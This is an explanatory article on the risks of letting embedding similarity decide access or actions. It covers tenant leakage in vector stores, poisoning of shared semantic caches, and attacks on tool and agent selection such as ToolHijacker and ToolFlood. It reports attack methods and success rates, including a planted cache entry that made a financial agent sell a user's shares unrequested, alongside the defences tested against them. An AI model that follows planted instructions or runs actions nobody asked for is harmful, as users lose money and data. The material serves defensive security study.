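# Embeddings in access and action decisions: whether a semantic match can carry authority, and how to keep embeddings within one tenant

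## What an embedding match is, and what it means to give it authority

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a piece of text, an image, a face or a request. Developers train the model to give inputs with similar meanings nearby lists, so ordinary software can sort and search by meaning instead of exact wording. "I can't log in any more" and "please reset my password" share no words, but a good embedding model places them close together. Search engines, support desks and assistants built on large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots) rely on this property.

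Software can also use such a match to route a complaint, choose the documents that an assistant reads, or trigger an action in a customer's account. This raises the question of whether software can safely use a measure of similarity to decide who gets access or what an AI system does. A related problem is that when several companies keep their embeddings on the same servers, one company's search can return another's data.

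### From text to a score

To compare two embeddings, software usually takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The similarity score is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both lists have length one, the score is simply a · b. A threshold is the score above which the software treats two items as a match.

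Suppose a support desk sorts messages into two classes, using a model that produces only two numbers per message. Real models produce hundreds or thousands. The desk has two old requests for a password reset, whose embeddings are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28). Averaging them gives (0.96, 0), and scaling that to length one gives (1, 0), the class average for "reset password". The same steps give (0, 1) for old requests to close an account.

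A new message has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Its score against "reset password" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and its score against "close account" is 0.6, so the software labels it a password reset. The desk could instead compare the message with every stored example and copy the label of the nearest one, which is (0.96, 0.28), with a score of 0.936. Both methods give the same label, but a threshold of 0.9 would accept the message under the second method and reject it under the first. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model and method produced it.

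Now the sender adds a sentence about being tired of the service, and the embedding moves to (0.6, 0.8). The scores swap and the label changes to "close account". The sender's identity, account and rights have not changed. The two versions score 0.96 against each other, so they are closer to each other than either is to its own class average.

Raising the threshold does not fix this. At 0.9, with class averages, both versions fail and a customer goes without help. Anyone who copies the phrasing of a typical closure request still lands near (0, 1) and scores close to 1, whoever owns the account. A strict threshold screens out unusual wording but not the wrong person, because the score isn't based on any fact about the person. A designer might add "role: account owner" to the text before computing the embedding, but the role is then only one of many influences on the embedding's direction, and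 enough other wording can outweigh it.

### Stores, tenants and permissions

Systems usually keep embeddings in a vector store, a database that returns the stored items nearest to a query. Retrieval fetches those items and places them in a language model's input, so that the model can answer from a company's own documents. Most systems ask the store for a fixed number of results, the "top k", instead of setting a similarity threshold. A search for the top one returns the best-ranked passage even when every passage scores badly, as the developer Eric (2026) points out in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, a Chinese-language article on the security of vector databases.

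Many vector stores serve several tenants, which are customer organisations that share the same software and storage. Keeping tenants apart depends on two steps that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who a user or program is, and authorization determines what that user or program may read or do. In a shared system, the server normally authorizes a request by taking a tenant identifier from the authenticated session and comparing it with the identifier on each record.

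Similarity does neither job, and Eric measured what happens when a search relies on it alone. Eric searched invented refund policies for two tenants, Alpha and Beta, using one question about the refund window in days for a product called Enterprise Plus. Each embedding had 768 numbers.

| Document | Refund window | Score against the question |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha's approved policy | 30 days | 0.716 |
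| Alpha's unapproved policy | 180 days | 0.783 |
| Beta's policy | 365 days | 0.805 |

When Eric searched Alpha's approved policy and Beta's policy together with no tenant filter, Beta's ranked first. With a filter that admitted only Alpha's records, the approved policy ranked first. But when he included an unapproved Alpha document, it outranked the approved policy, and the filter let it through because it had the right tenant label. Eric had written the two texts that outranked the approved policy to echo the question, without using any optimisation. Four searches over a handful of documents are too few to estimate an attack rate, but they show how easily a ranking can be changed and why a safe search needs a permission test before ranking. Embedding text also doesn't anonymise it, since attackers can often recover much of the original.

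Retrieval also creates a risk of prompt injection, in which a model follows text placed in its input as if it were an instruction from its user. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the retrieved passages reach the model as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between what to obey and what to read. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to recommend the candidate in a résumé, using white text on a white background. When a recruiter later asks about the applicant's qualifications, the system correctly retrieves the résumé as relevant, and the model follows the hidden instruction.

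### Three degrees of authority

How much harm a wrong match does depends on how far the surrounding software lets the score settle the outcome. A match can have three degrees of authority:

- **Advising.** The score puts a label on a ticket, and a clerk reads the ticket and can change the label. A mistake costs the clerk some time.
- **Selecting.** The score determines which passages a model reads, or which tools it gets to choose from. Something else makes the final choice, but only among the things that the match let in.
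- **Deciding.** The score passes a threshold and the software grants access or runs the action, with no further check.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) similarly insists on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Prediction and recommendation correspond roughly to advising, and decision and execution to deciding. Selecting has no obvious place among the four stages because it comes before them and shapes the material they work on. The paper also separates access control, which governs the data a program may reach, from action control, which governs, at the moment of action, what the program may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them.

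How much authority a match has depends on the system around the score, and it can change while the score stays the same. At the support desk, a clerk at first reads each ticket labelled "close account". Later, to save time, someone writes a script that closes the account on every ticket with that label. The match has gone from advising to deciding, although the embedding model and the threshold are unchanged. One way to find a match's authority is to trace what happens after it until some check uses information other than the text, such as the session's identity or a person's approval. The match decides if the action happens before any such check.

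Selecting is the degree of authority that designers most easily underrate. A model given three passages out of ten thousand will treat those three as the facts, and a person reviewing its answer may never learn what the search left out. Whether selecting amounts to deciding depends on the case. If the search offers the model only one tool, and the model tends to use whatever it gets, selecting that tool is nearly the same as deciding to use it.

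### What an access enforcer has to do

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson set out a computer security standard for any mechanism that enforces access. He described a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data against the user's permissions. The system must always invoke this component, which must be tamperproof and small enough for people to verify completely.

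A similarity score can pass the first test, whether every request goes through a piece of code, because engineers can route requests through a scoring step just as they can through any other step.

The verdict on tampering is more mixed. One way to tamper is to alter the stored vectors. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) examines this for collections of documents that a publisher ships with precomputed embeddings. The attacker needs write access to the collection, so the likely attacker is a compromised publisher or an insider. The margins between results were small in every corpus tested, so a check that tolerates small numerical differences leaves room for manipulation. A tolerance calibrated on INT8 inference, in which the model runs on coarsely rounded numbers, left 98 to 100% of queries exposed. The receiving device can fix this by recomputing the vectors from the text and discarding the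 shipped ones.

No such repair exists for the other route, which is to write the text that the model scores. Strictly speaking, this isn't tampering in Anderson's sense, since the code and the stored vectors stay intact. Anyone can supply the wording that a similarity score requires. A password check also takes its input from the person asking, but it requires something outsiders don't have, and a signed session token is something they can't forge.

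A score fails the third test most clearly. A reviewer can check in a minute the few lines of code that multiply two lists and compare the result with 0.9. But the embedding model determines which texts match, and its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. Nobody can list the texts that it will place within the threshold of a given example, and some of those matches will be wrong. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), on web security in systems built on language models, notes that embeddings sometimes assign high similarity scores to semantically incorrect inputs, and describes this as a risk in security-sensitive applications. A collision is a pair of texts with different meanings whose embeddings are close enough to count as a match.

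Anderson's third test is so strict that mainstream operating systems, which run to millions of lines of code, don't meet it either. But their access rules have a stated meaning. A programmer can test the rule "the record's tenant identifier must equal the session's tenant identifier", and a reviewer can find violations of it. With a rule like "the request must mean roughly the same as these examples", they have no comparable way to tell a bug from a borderline case.

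### The confused deputy

A system can check permissions correctly and still go wrong if it checks the wrong party's permissions. Norm Hardy named this the confused deputy problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the file that held the billing records, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the billing records were lost. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler used its own authority when acting for the user.

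The support desk becomes one once its assistant can close any account. Suppose someone other than the account holder sends a message whose embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The score selects the closure tool, and the assistant calls it. The account system confirms that the assistant has permission to close accounts, but nothing checks the sender.

OWASP describes the same structure in its current text on prompt injection, which the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術 reproduces in its column *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026). An attacker plants text in an issue tracker, feedback form or support ticket. The user's LLM then acts "under its own elevated credentials" and copies repositories or dumps databases that the attacker could not have reached directly.

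Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who has to supply such a token cannot make the compiler write to a file that the user couldn't already write to. The equivalent for the support desk would be to run the account closure with the sender's own session rights. If a message was misread, the account system would then refuse to close anyone else's account, though the error could still close the sender's own.

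### How OWASP lists the risk

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation. Many companies use its ranked lists of security risks as a baseline, though the lists have no legal force. Its list for LLM applications first gave embeddings their own entry, LLM08:2025, in the 2025 edition. The entry covers five risks: unauthorized access and leakage, leaks between tenants or conflicts between data sources, recovery of text from embeddings, poisoned data, and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour. These range from breaches, such as one tenant reading another's contracts, to matters of quality, such as the entry's own scenario of an assistant that gives less sympathetic advice about student debt after retrieval. The first countermeasure listed is a permission-aware store with strict partitions between groups of users.

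OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of its LLM Top 10 August 3, 2026. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses has moved from LLM08 to LLM09:2026, and LLM08 is now Hidden Context Exposure, so a reference to "LLM08" without a year is ambiguous. The drop of one place is weak evidence about the danger. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a vendor's guide to the list, three quarters of the weight in the new ranking came from a community vote and one quarter from recorded incidents, of which OWASP could classify 6,639.

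The content has changed more than the rank. By Eric's account, the 2026 entry treats the embedding layer as a trust boundary, a place where a system must stop taking its inputs on faith, and it covers six attacks:

- leakage between tenants
- recovery of text from embeddings
- poisoning at the moment of retrieval
- jamming, which disrupts retrieval
- membership inference, or working out whether a given item is in the store
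- poisoning of shared answer caches and of the software that removes duplicates

That list no longer includes the sympathy problem. Respan adds that these attacks exploit the geometry of the embedding space and the mechanics of search, so many of them work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. A prompt-injection filter would miss those. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that attackers in a shared system may infer things about other customers' documents even with authentication controls in place. Eric reports that OWASP recommends putting the tenant restriction inside the index query and having the server verify it, and advises against filtering after the search.

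All of this concerns what a search may reveal or what may corrupt it. A match that triggers an action fits better under another entry, Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. In Respan's summary of the countermeasures, privileged calls go through a deterministic policy engine, which applies fixed rules and checks the intent and arguments again when the call runs. The system may still propose closing an account based on a similarity score, but the rule that permits the closure looks at the session. In the September announcement from OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly called for security that assumes AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and puts enforceable controls around what it can access,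 decide and do.

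## A shared answer cache that returned an attacker's reply

A semantic cache reduces the cost of running a language model by reusing its replies to similar questions. It stores each question and its embedding with the model's reply, then compares the embedding of every new question with the stored ones. If the best similarity score reaches the threshold, the lookup is a hit, and the cache returns the stored reply without running the model. For example, someone who asks "how do I get my money back?" receives the reply that the model wrote for an earlier customer who asked about refunds.

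This match has the highest degree of authority, because the reply goes to the user unchecked once the match is scored. The risk is greater with agents, language models that can use tools such as a calendar or a trading account. Some caches store the tool call that followed a question, so a hit repeats the action. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a call to a weather service, stored under a question about the weather in Tokyo. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer semantic caches to cloud customers, who put them in front of their own chatbots. The most widely adopted open-source version is GPTCache.

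### How often the old answer fits

*GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) reported that, at a threshold of 0.8, up to 68.8% of questions produced a hit and more than 97% of the hits were correct. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) found much higher error rates, with no attacker involved, in two other collections, one of chatbot prompts from the comparison site LMArena and one of search queries.

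| Threshold | LMArena: hits | LMArena: errors | Search queries: hits | Search queries: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 28.1% | 4.66% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 10.9% | 1.37% |

Search queries are short and full of keywords, so more of them get similar embeddings. A threshold of 0.99 removes most of the errors, but also most of the cache hits. *MeanCache* (2024) found that the best threshold also varies with the embedding model, so an operator can't simply copy one from another system.

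Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that 84.2% of cache hits on LMArena prompts were wrong when they used a small embedding model called e5 and a threshold of 0.90. They counted a hit as right only when the benchmark listed both prompts as equivalent. The gap between this figure and the 11.4% in the table, also for LMArena prompts, suggests that no single error rate describes semantic caching.

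They also explain why no threshold fixes the problem. Suppose the cache holds an answer to one question and receives two new ones, a paraphrase that the stored answer fits and a question with an extra condition that it doesn't fit. If the question with the extra condition scores at least as high as the paraphrase, every threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the other question. Such pairs are common because an added condition can completely change the right answer while barely changing the embedding.

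### Why an embedding can't do the job of a hash

Many other caches avoid these errors by requiring an exact match. They pass each input through a hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short code, and reuse a stored item only if the codes are identical. In a cryptographic hash, flipping one bit of the input should flip each bit of the output with a probability of one half, which is called the avalanche effect. Similar inputs therefore get unrelated codes, and nobody can approach a chosen code by adjusting the wording. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) estimates that finding two inputs with the same code under SHA-256, a standard hash, would take about 2^128 computations, which is infeasible.

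A semantic cache uses a looser rule. If f(p) is the embedding of a prompt p, sim is the similarity score and τ is the threshold, then:

match(p₁, p₂) is true when sim(f(p₁), f(p₂)) ≥ τ, and false otherwise.

A semantic cache is only useful if a small change in a prompt's wording leaves its embedding f(p) almost unchanged. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this property locality and argue that it conflicts with collision resistance, because the cache needs similar inputs to share a key while a secure hash needs to scatter them. Locality also lets an attacker change a prompt slightly, check whether its embedding has moved closer to a target, and repeat. This doesn't work against a cryptographic hash because its output doesn't move gradually towards a target as the input changes.

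Exact-match caches can also fail if their builders choose a weak hash. The model-serving program vLLM used a fast, non-cryptographic hash in its cache of the model's intermediate results, and Wu, Ying and colleagues found a collision in about 30 minutes on two processor cores. vLLM's developers have since added SHA-256 as an option. A semantic cache has no equivalent fix, because with SHA-256 keys it would stop matching paraphrases.

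Zhang, Liu and colleagues also derive a minimum for the share of hits that are wrong. Let h be the probability that a question hits a given stored reply, and c the probability that reusing the reply would be correct. Then:

P(wrong | hit) ≥ 1 − c / h

Correct hits can't outnumber the questions that the reply suits, so they make up at most c of all questions. Wrong hits must then make up at least h − c, and dividing by h gives the bound. For example, if a reply suits 400 of 1,000 questions and the cache returns it for 500, at least 100 of those 500 hits are wrong, which is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 20%.

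This bound supports only a limited conclusion. Its proof doesn't mention embeddings, so it holds for any cache, and when h is no larger than c, the minimum is zero or negative and rules nothing out. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the questions. An ideal embedding model could place paraphrases together and still keep different meanings apart, so locality alone doesn't prove that collisions are easy to find, and experiments are needed to determine whether they are.

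### Planting a reply

In experiments by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the attacker is an ordinary user of a service whose customers share one cache. The attacker can send prompts and read replies, but can't edit the cache and doesn't know its embedding model or threshold. The attacker writes a prompt that contains a malicious instruction, plus extra text that moves the embedding closer to that of a question other people are likely to ask. To find that text, the attacker uses a public embedding model in place of the hidden one. The service's language model answers the prompt, and the cache stores the answer and returns it to the next person who asks the targeted question. Response times help the attacker check the result, since cached replies come back faster.

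Prompt injection typed into a chatbot normally affects only the session of the person who typed it. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that a shared cache removes that limit.

For the main test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues sampled 50 benign questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering collection, and took malicious instructions from a set of 4,185 they had built with GPT-5.2. They ran GPTCache at a threshold of 0.8 in front of Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. On average, 86.9% of the benign questions hit a planted entry, and 81.1% produced a reply that showed the injected behaviour. This version of the attack tested every candidate on the target itself, which is slow because each failed entry has to expire before the next attempt. A quicker version did most of its testing on the stand-in and reached 83.1%. On commercial services, the slower version's hit rates were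 80.6% on AWS Bedrock and 88.3% on Azure. Fifty questions is a small sample, so differences of a few points between these figures mean little.

The choice of stand-in matters more. The researchers tried four small public models in every combination of stand-in and target. Hit rates ranged from 92.1% to 94.0% when the two were the same, and from 49.8% to 86.9% when they differed. The best mixed pair used BGE as the stand-in for e5. The main GPTCache test used the same pair, so its result reflects a favorable choice, but results on the two cloud services were about as high.

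Other groups have found similar results. In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the attack with full knowledge of the embedding model and got hit rates of about 80%. Wu, Wang and colleagues showed that the planted text needn't look strange. They added wrong or promotional content to a target question in plain words and, without knowing the embedding models, succeeded in 82% of attempts on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba. In a test on GPTCache, a planted entry matched 95.7% of rewordings of its target question. Because these prompts contain the target question, they are close to it in meaning, and even a better embedding model might place them together. This strengthens the case that the weakness is inherent.

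Live traffic would make the attack harder to sustain. If an honest user has already asked a popular question, the cached answer to it may outscore the planted one. Entries also expire, so an attacker has to keep planting them. Under Alibaba's default settings, they last ten seconds. Wu, Wang and colleagues ran their cloud tests on their own installations with simulated users, so they harmed no real customers. When they reported the weakness, Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised a warning in its documentation, while Amazon and Microsoft said they were still investigating.

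### When the stored item is an action

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also attacked an agent whose cache stored tool calls and their results. They took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that lists the correct tool for each request, and planted a command that displays a system file. The collision succeeded in 90.6% of cases. The reported tool selection rate fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and answer accuracy from 87.0% to 3.2%.

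The paper defines the 8.7% tool selection rate under attack as the share of cases in which the agent picked the attacker's tool. By that definition, a low figure would mean that the attack had mostly failed, yet the researchers treat the drop as evidence of success. The number makes sense as the share of cases in which the agent still picked the right tool. The collision missed in 9.4% of cases, and if the agent picked the right tool in 93.2% of those, it would be right in about 8.8% of all cases, close to the reported 8.7%. The definition of accuracy under attack has the same flaw. Under this reading, the results show that the agent rarely completed the user's task, but not how often it ran the attacker's command.

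In a separate demonstration, the researchers built a financial agent that could place buy and sell orders. When a user asked for investment advice based on recent news, the agent normally answered cautiously and made no trade. The attacker first got the agent to produce a reply containing an order to sell 5,000 shares of a stock, and GPTCache stored it. When another user asked about market news, GPTCache matched the question to the planted reply and returned it, and the agent placed the sell order in that user's account. This single demonstration shows that the full attack can work, but not how often it would succeed.

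The system never checked whether the user had asked for a sale. Running the action with the requester's own rights, which is the remedy for a confused deputy, wouldn't help here. The request came from the account holder, who is allowed to sell, so a permission check on the order would pass.

### Secret salts and text filters

Zhang, Liu and colleagues examined three defences. The first comes from password storage, where a system adds a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. The researchers added the same secret salt of five tokens (words or parts of words) to every question before computing its embedding, so an outsider couldn't reproduce the exact embeddings. The best of three ways of adding the salt lowered the hit rate by 21.0 percentage points, and the worst by 9.5, so most attacks still succeeded. Locality probably explains this, because the same short addition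 shifts the planted question and the victim's question in similar ways and leaves them close together.

Salts work better in exact-match caches. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) covers caches that reuse the model's work on the opening words of a prompt. It recommends a separate salt for each trust domain (a group of users who can safely share a cache). With a cryptographic hash, groups with different salts get unrelated keys, so in practice they never match. In the semantic cache, however, the attacker and the victim used the same salt.

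The second defence refuses to store text with high perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a passage. Random-looking strings tend to score high. Zhang, Liu and colleagues plotted the perplexity of planted and ordinary questions but gave no detection rate, and their attack already favoured fluent text. In tests by Liang and colleagues, a perplexity filter lowered the collision attack's hit rate only from 80% to 65%. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested such a filter against the plain-worded attack and found that, on average, only 22% of the prompts it flagged were malicious.

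Zhang, Yao and colleagues, whose team shares members with the first, later compared defences on about 2,400 planted entries. They set each defence to reject about 5% of legitimate hits. The table shows the share of planted entries that each defence blocked.

| Defence | Optimised collisions | Wrong answer added with a template | Wrong answer worked into a fluent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% |
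| Perplexity filter | 42.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Secret salt | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% |
| Comparison with the start of a fresh answer | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% |
| Deletion test | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% |

The salt did much better here than in the earlier test, possibly in part because the researchers also adjusted its threshold to use up the 5% allowance. A stricter threshold alone stopped 95.5% of the optimised collisions. Both defences let through most entries written in fluent text.

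The team's deletion test removes parts of the stored question and measures whether the remainder moves closer to the user's question. In one example, a planted question about when Samuel Blackwell died included the year 1945. Its similarity to the user's question rose from 0.974 to 0.996 when the test removed the year. Such a rise suggests that someone added text to steer the answer. A second check looks for signs that the removed words influenced the stored answer, so that the cache doesn't reject a question for containing a harmless phrase like "please tell me". The test adds about 0.02 milliseconds per hit, compared with 4.4 seconds for the judge. The test assumes that the stored question contains everything the attacker wrote.

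Liang and colleagues proposed the comparison with a fresh answer as a defence. A small model drafts the first 20 tokens of a new reply, and the cache returns the stored reply only if its opening is similar. In their own tests, the defence reduced the hit rate of the two main attacks to between 0% and 4% and kept the legitimate hit rate at 85% to 93%. It was less effective against a variant in which the stored reply begins with the correct answer and adds the harmful part later, which succeeded in 17% of attempts.

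GPTCache's developers have accepted a patch from Wu, Ying and colleagues that lets operators use a language model to review each cache hit. In the researchers' tests, such a review reduced the average rate of poisoned hits from 66% to 27%. An attacker can compensate by making more attempts, since generating 500 poisoned questions cost about $0.75.

### A separate cache for each user

The third defence adds a condition that wording can't influence. Each entry carries the identifier of the user who created it, and a question q from user u hits entry i only when:

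uᵢ = u and sim(f(q), f(pᵢ)) ≥ τ

If the server takes the identifier from the authenticated session, as with tenant identifiers in a vector store, entries planted by one user never reach another user.

The tenant identifier has to stay outside the embedded text. Wu, Ying and colleagues describe exact-match caches that hash the identifier together with the data, which works because any change to the identifier produces an unrelated hash. In an embedding, other wording could outweigh the identifier, as it could the "role: account owner" label at the support desk.

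Giving each user a separate cache lowers the hit rate and leads to more calls to the model and duplicate entries. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks but don't measure them. Wu, Wang and colleagues expect the loss to be serious because one person rarely asks similar questions repeatedly. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) offers some evidence from caches that match the opening words of prompts. In a workload where users repeated one another's prompts but never their own, separate caches had a hit rate of zero. A semantic cache split by user would also have little to reuse in that workload.

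Sharing a cache within each tenant but not across tenants recovers some of the savings. Microsoft supports this in Azure with a "vary-by" setting, but the customer writes the expression that divides the cache and so has to know where the boundary lies. In Microsoft's documentation, a smaller score threshold means a stricter match, so an operator who copied 0.8 from a GPTCache guide would get a much looser match than intended.

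Separating tenants also prevents a leak that needs no attacker. *Safety as Computation* (2026) proves that, for any threshold below 1, a shared semantic cache will for some questions give a tenant an answer derived from personal data that the tenant has no right to use. The paper's theorem does not estimate how common such questions are.

### Collisions inside one cache

Giving each tenant its own cache limits who can fill it, but each cache still matches questions in the same way. In a public chatbot, the tenant is the company that runs it, and all its customers may share one cache. Separate caches protect other companies from a malicious customer, but not this company's other customers. Employees of one tenant can also have different rights. If a payroll manager asks about salaries and a junior colleague later asks something similar, the cache may return the manager's answer. Caches therefore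 have to be separated by what people may read, which can be a narrower boundary than the tenant.

Even a cache with a single user can return the wrong item. "Sell 50 shares" and "sell 500 shares" differ by one character, and a person who works on one subject all day will produce many such near-duplicates. Zhang, Yao and colleagues note that some systems build the key from only the last message of a conversation. A user who types "yes, go ahead" in two conversations produces identical keys for two different requests. Their similarity score is 1, so no threshold can separate them. Including the whole conversation in the key would help with that case, but not with the two share orders.

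An operator might accept some errors of this kind in written answers and give users a button to request a fresh reply. A wrong trade is harder to undo. The simplest protection is to keep tool calls out of the cache, so that the agent works out each action from the current request.

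## Choosing a tool, an agent or a model by its description

An agent that caches its tool calls reuses an earlier choice of tool, but most agents choose again for each request. In a large system, an embedding match often narrows the options first. Each tool's publisher supplies its name, a list of inputs and a plain-language description. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, and some public MCP catalogues let almost anyone publish.

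A model can read ten or twenty descriptions with every request, but not ten thousand. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, set out the usual solution in two steps. If q is the request, D the library of descriptions and f the embedding model, then:

shortlist = the k descriptions d in D with the highest sim(f(q), f(d))

chosen tool = the language model's pick from the shortlist

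In the terms used earlier, the search selects and the model decides. A tool that misses the shortlist might as well not exist.

Some systems choose between agents in a similar way. A program called a router assigns each request to one of several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. Other routers choose between language models, sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard requests to a stronger one. In all these systems, the choice depends partly on text from people outside the platform, namely the publishers who write the descriptions and the users who write the requests.

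### Descriptions written to win

Shi, Yuan and colleagues built ToolHijacker, the first prompt injection attack on tool selection. The attacker publishes a single tool and can't see the library, the embedding model, the language model or the number of tools shortlisted (k). The tool's description has two parts. The first is meant to get the tool onto the shortlist, and the attacker writes it by asking a language model to describe a tool that would serve several sample requests. The second is meant to get the tool chosen from the shortlist, so the attacker tests variants on a stand-in model and keeps those that succeed.

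In a library of 9,650 tools, the search put the planted tool in the top five for at least 95% of the targeted requests. GPT-4o then chose it for 85.1% of requests, and for 96.4% in a smaller library of 199 tools. For one task, the researchers also tested each part of the description alone:

| Text in the planted description | Reached the top five | GPT-4o chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
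| Only the part written for the search | 100% | 5% |
| Only the part written for the model | 65% | 63% |

A high similarity score got the planted tool considered, but the model rarely picked it without the second passage. Shortening the list gave little protection. With k = 1, the planted tool ranked first for 89% of requests, and the model chose it in all of those cases.

Models newer than GPT-4o aren't clearly safer. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, got GPT-5 to choose a planted tool in up to 92.1% of cases. They gave the agent ten tools directly, so this figure measures the model's choice and not the search. Their tool descriptions are also harder to detect than ToolHijacker's, which tend to contain phrases like "always choose this tool". A detector based on a language model flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions. Dai and colleagues' method favours fluent text,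 and none of five detectors flagged more than 4.25% of the descriptions it produced.

People were no better at spotting the planted descriptions. Participants ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6), and the planted ones had an average rank of 4.00, compared with 4.03 for honest ones. Random ordering would give 3.5, so the participants barely recognised the honest descriptions either. Many MCP programs show the user a tool's description and ask for confirmation before running it, but these results suggest that this step offers little protection against a well-written fake.

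*ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) describes an attack on the shortlist itself. The attacker publishes many tools whose descriptions together cover the ways people might phrase a task. In a catalogue of 11,759 tools, this took an average of 145 planted tools per task, about 1.2% of the catalogue. The planted tools filled all five places on the shortlist for 91% of new requests for the task. With each of three models, the agent chose a planted tool in about 95% of cases. When planted tools fill the shortlist, a more careful model can only decline to use any tool.

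With 100 planted tools and no defence, the agent chose an attacker's tool in 84.8% of cases. A prompt-injection filter left that figure unchanged, since the descriptions contained no instructions. The best of six defences allowed each publisher at most two places on the shortlist, which lowered the rate to 41.4%. An attacker with several accounts could get around this limit, so its effectiveness depends on the platform's checks on who is publishing. Jawad and Brunel leave out catalogues that a company vets itself. An attacker there would first have to compromise a trusted publisher, so a firm whose agents use only approved tools faces a much smaller problem.

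Platforms could also generate each description from the tool's code instead of using the publisher's text, as *TRUSTDESC* (2026) does. But the publisher also writes the code, and the paper's threat model allows for misleading material in it.

### Routing by measured results

Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Firewall*, remove descriptions from the choice of agent altogether. Their router, ANTAP, relies on tests that the platform runs before it admits an agent. The platform gives every agent the same set of questions and records +1 for a correct answer with no unauthorized tool call, and −1 otherwise. If Q holds the embeddings of the questions, one per row, and Y holds the marks, with one row per agent, then the router computes:

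W = Y(QQᵀ + λI)⁻¹Q

s = Wz

Here z is the embedding of a new request, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The result s contains one score per agent, and the agent with the highest score is chosen. Multiplying Q by z compares the new request with every test question, and the rest of the formula uses those comparisons to weight each agent's marks. An agent that did well on questions like the new one tends to score high. This is still an embedding match, but a publisher can't change any number in W by rewriting a description.

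In the main test, the platform used 1,000 exam questions to measure four honest agents and one malicious agent. The malicious agent's description contained an instruction to route requests to it. A router that reads descriptions with a language model followed that instruction in 75.3% of cases, while ANTAP chose the malicious agent in 0.2%. The comparison somewhat favors ANTAP, because the malicious agent failed every question by design, which gave it the worst possible record, and the rival router ran on a small model with three billion parameters.

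ANTAP seems to help in normal use. In a separate comparison, its choices led to a correct answer 62.8% of the time, against 45.6% for the language-model router, and each choice took 27 milliseconds instead of 428. However, the platform has to put every new agent through the full test beforehand.

ANTAP also did well against agents with a backdoor, which misbehave only when a request contains a trigger phrase. It picked them for at most 2.4% of the triggered requests, but half of its test questions had contained the trigger. When the researchers left those questions out, the rate stayed below 5%. They attribute the low rate to the backdoored agent's poor results on ordinary questions. It answered about a third of them correctly, compared with 71% for the best honest agent. A capable agent that behaved well during testing would not have such low scores to keep it from being picked. The measurements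 also would not show that a publisher had changed an agent after admission.

The person making the request can still influence the choice. Alsheich and colleagues tested this with harmful requests and a pool of agents that had no malicious members. They counted a success for the attacker when the router sent a request to an agent that complied. The attacker had full knowledge of the router and could add tokens to the request. Against EmbedLLM, a router that learns an embedding for each agent, the success rate rose from 64.2% with no added tokens to about 69.6% with one and above 86% with three. Against ANTAP, it was 54.6% with no added tokens and between 55% and 63% with any number of them.

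ANTAP is much harder to steer, but it sends more than half of the harmful requests to a compliant agent even when nobody attacks it. It had only 32 examples to learn from in this test. The scoring may also overstate the problem, because it counted any reply without one of 15 set refusal phrases as compliance. The paper's text gives starting rates of 64.8% for ANTAP and 69.9% for EmbedLLM, but its results table gives lower figures, which the test with added tokens also uses.

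### Sending a request to a cheaper or stronger model

Routers that choose between a strong and a weak language model usually estimate the probability that the strong one would give the better answer. They send the request to the strong model if the estimate reaches a threshold, and to the weak one otherwise. Some routers base the estimate on the request's similarity to past requests for which people compared the two models' answers, while others use a trained classifier.

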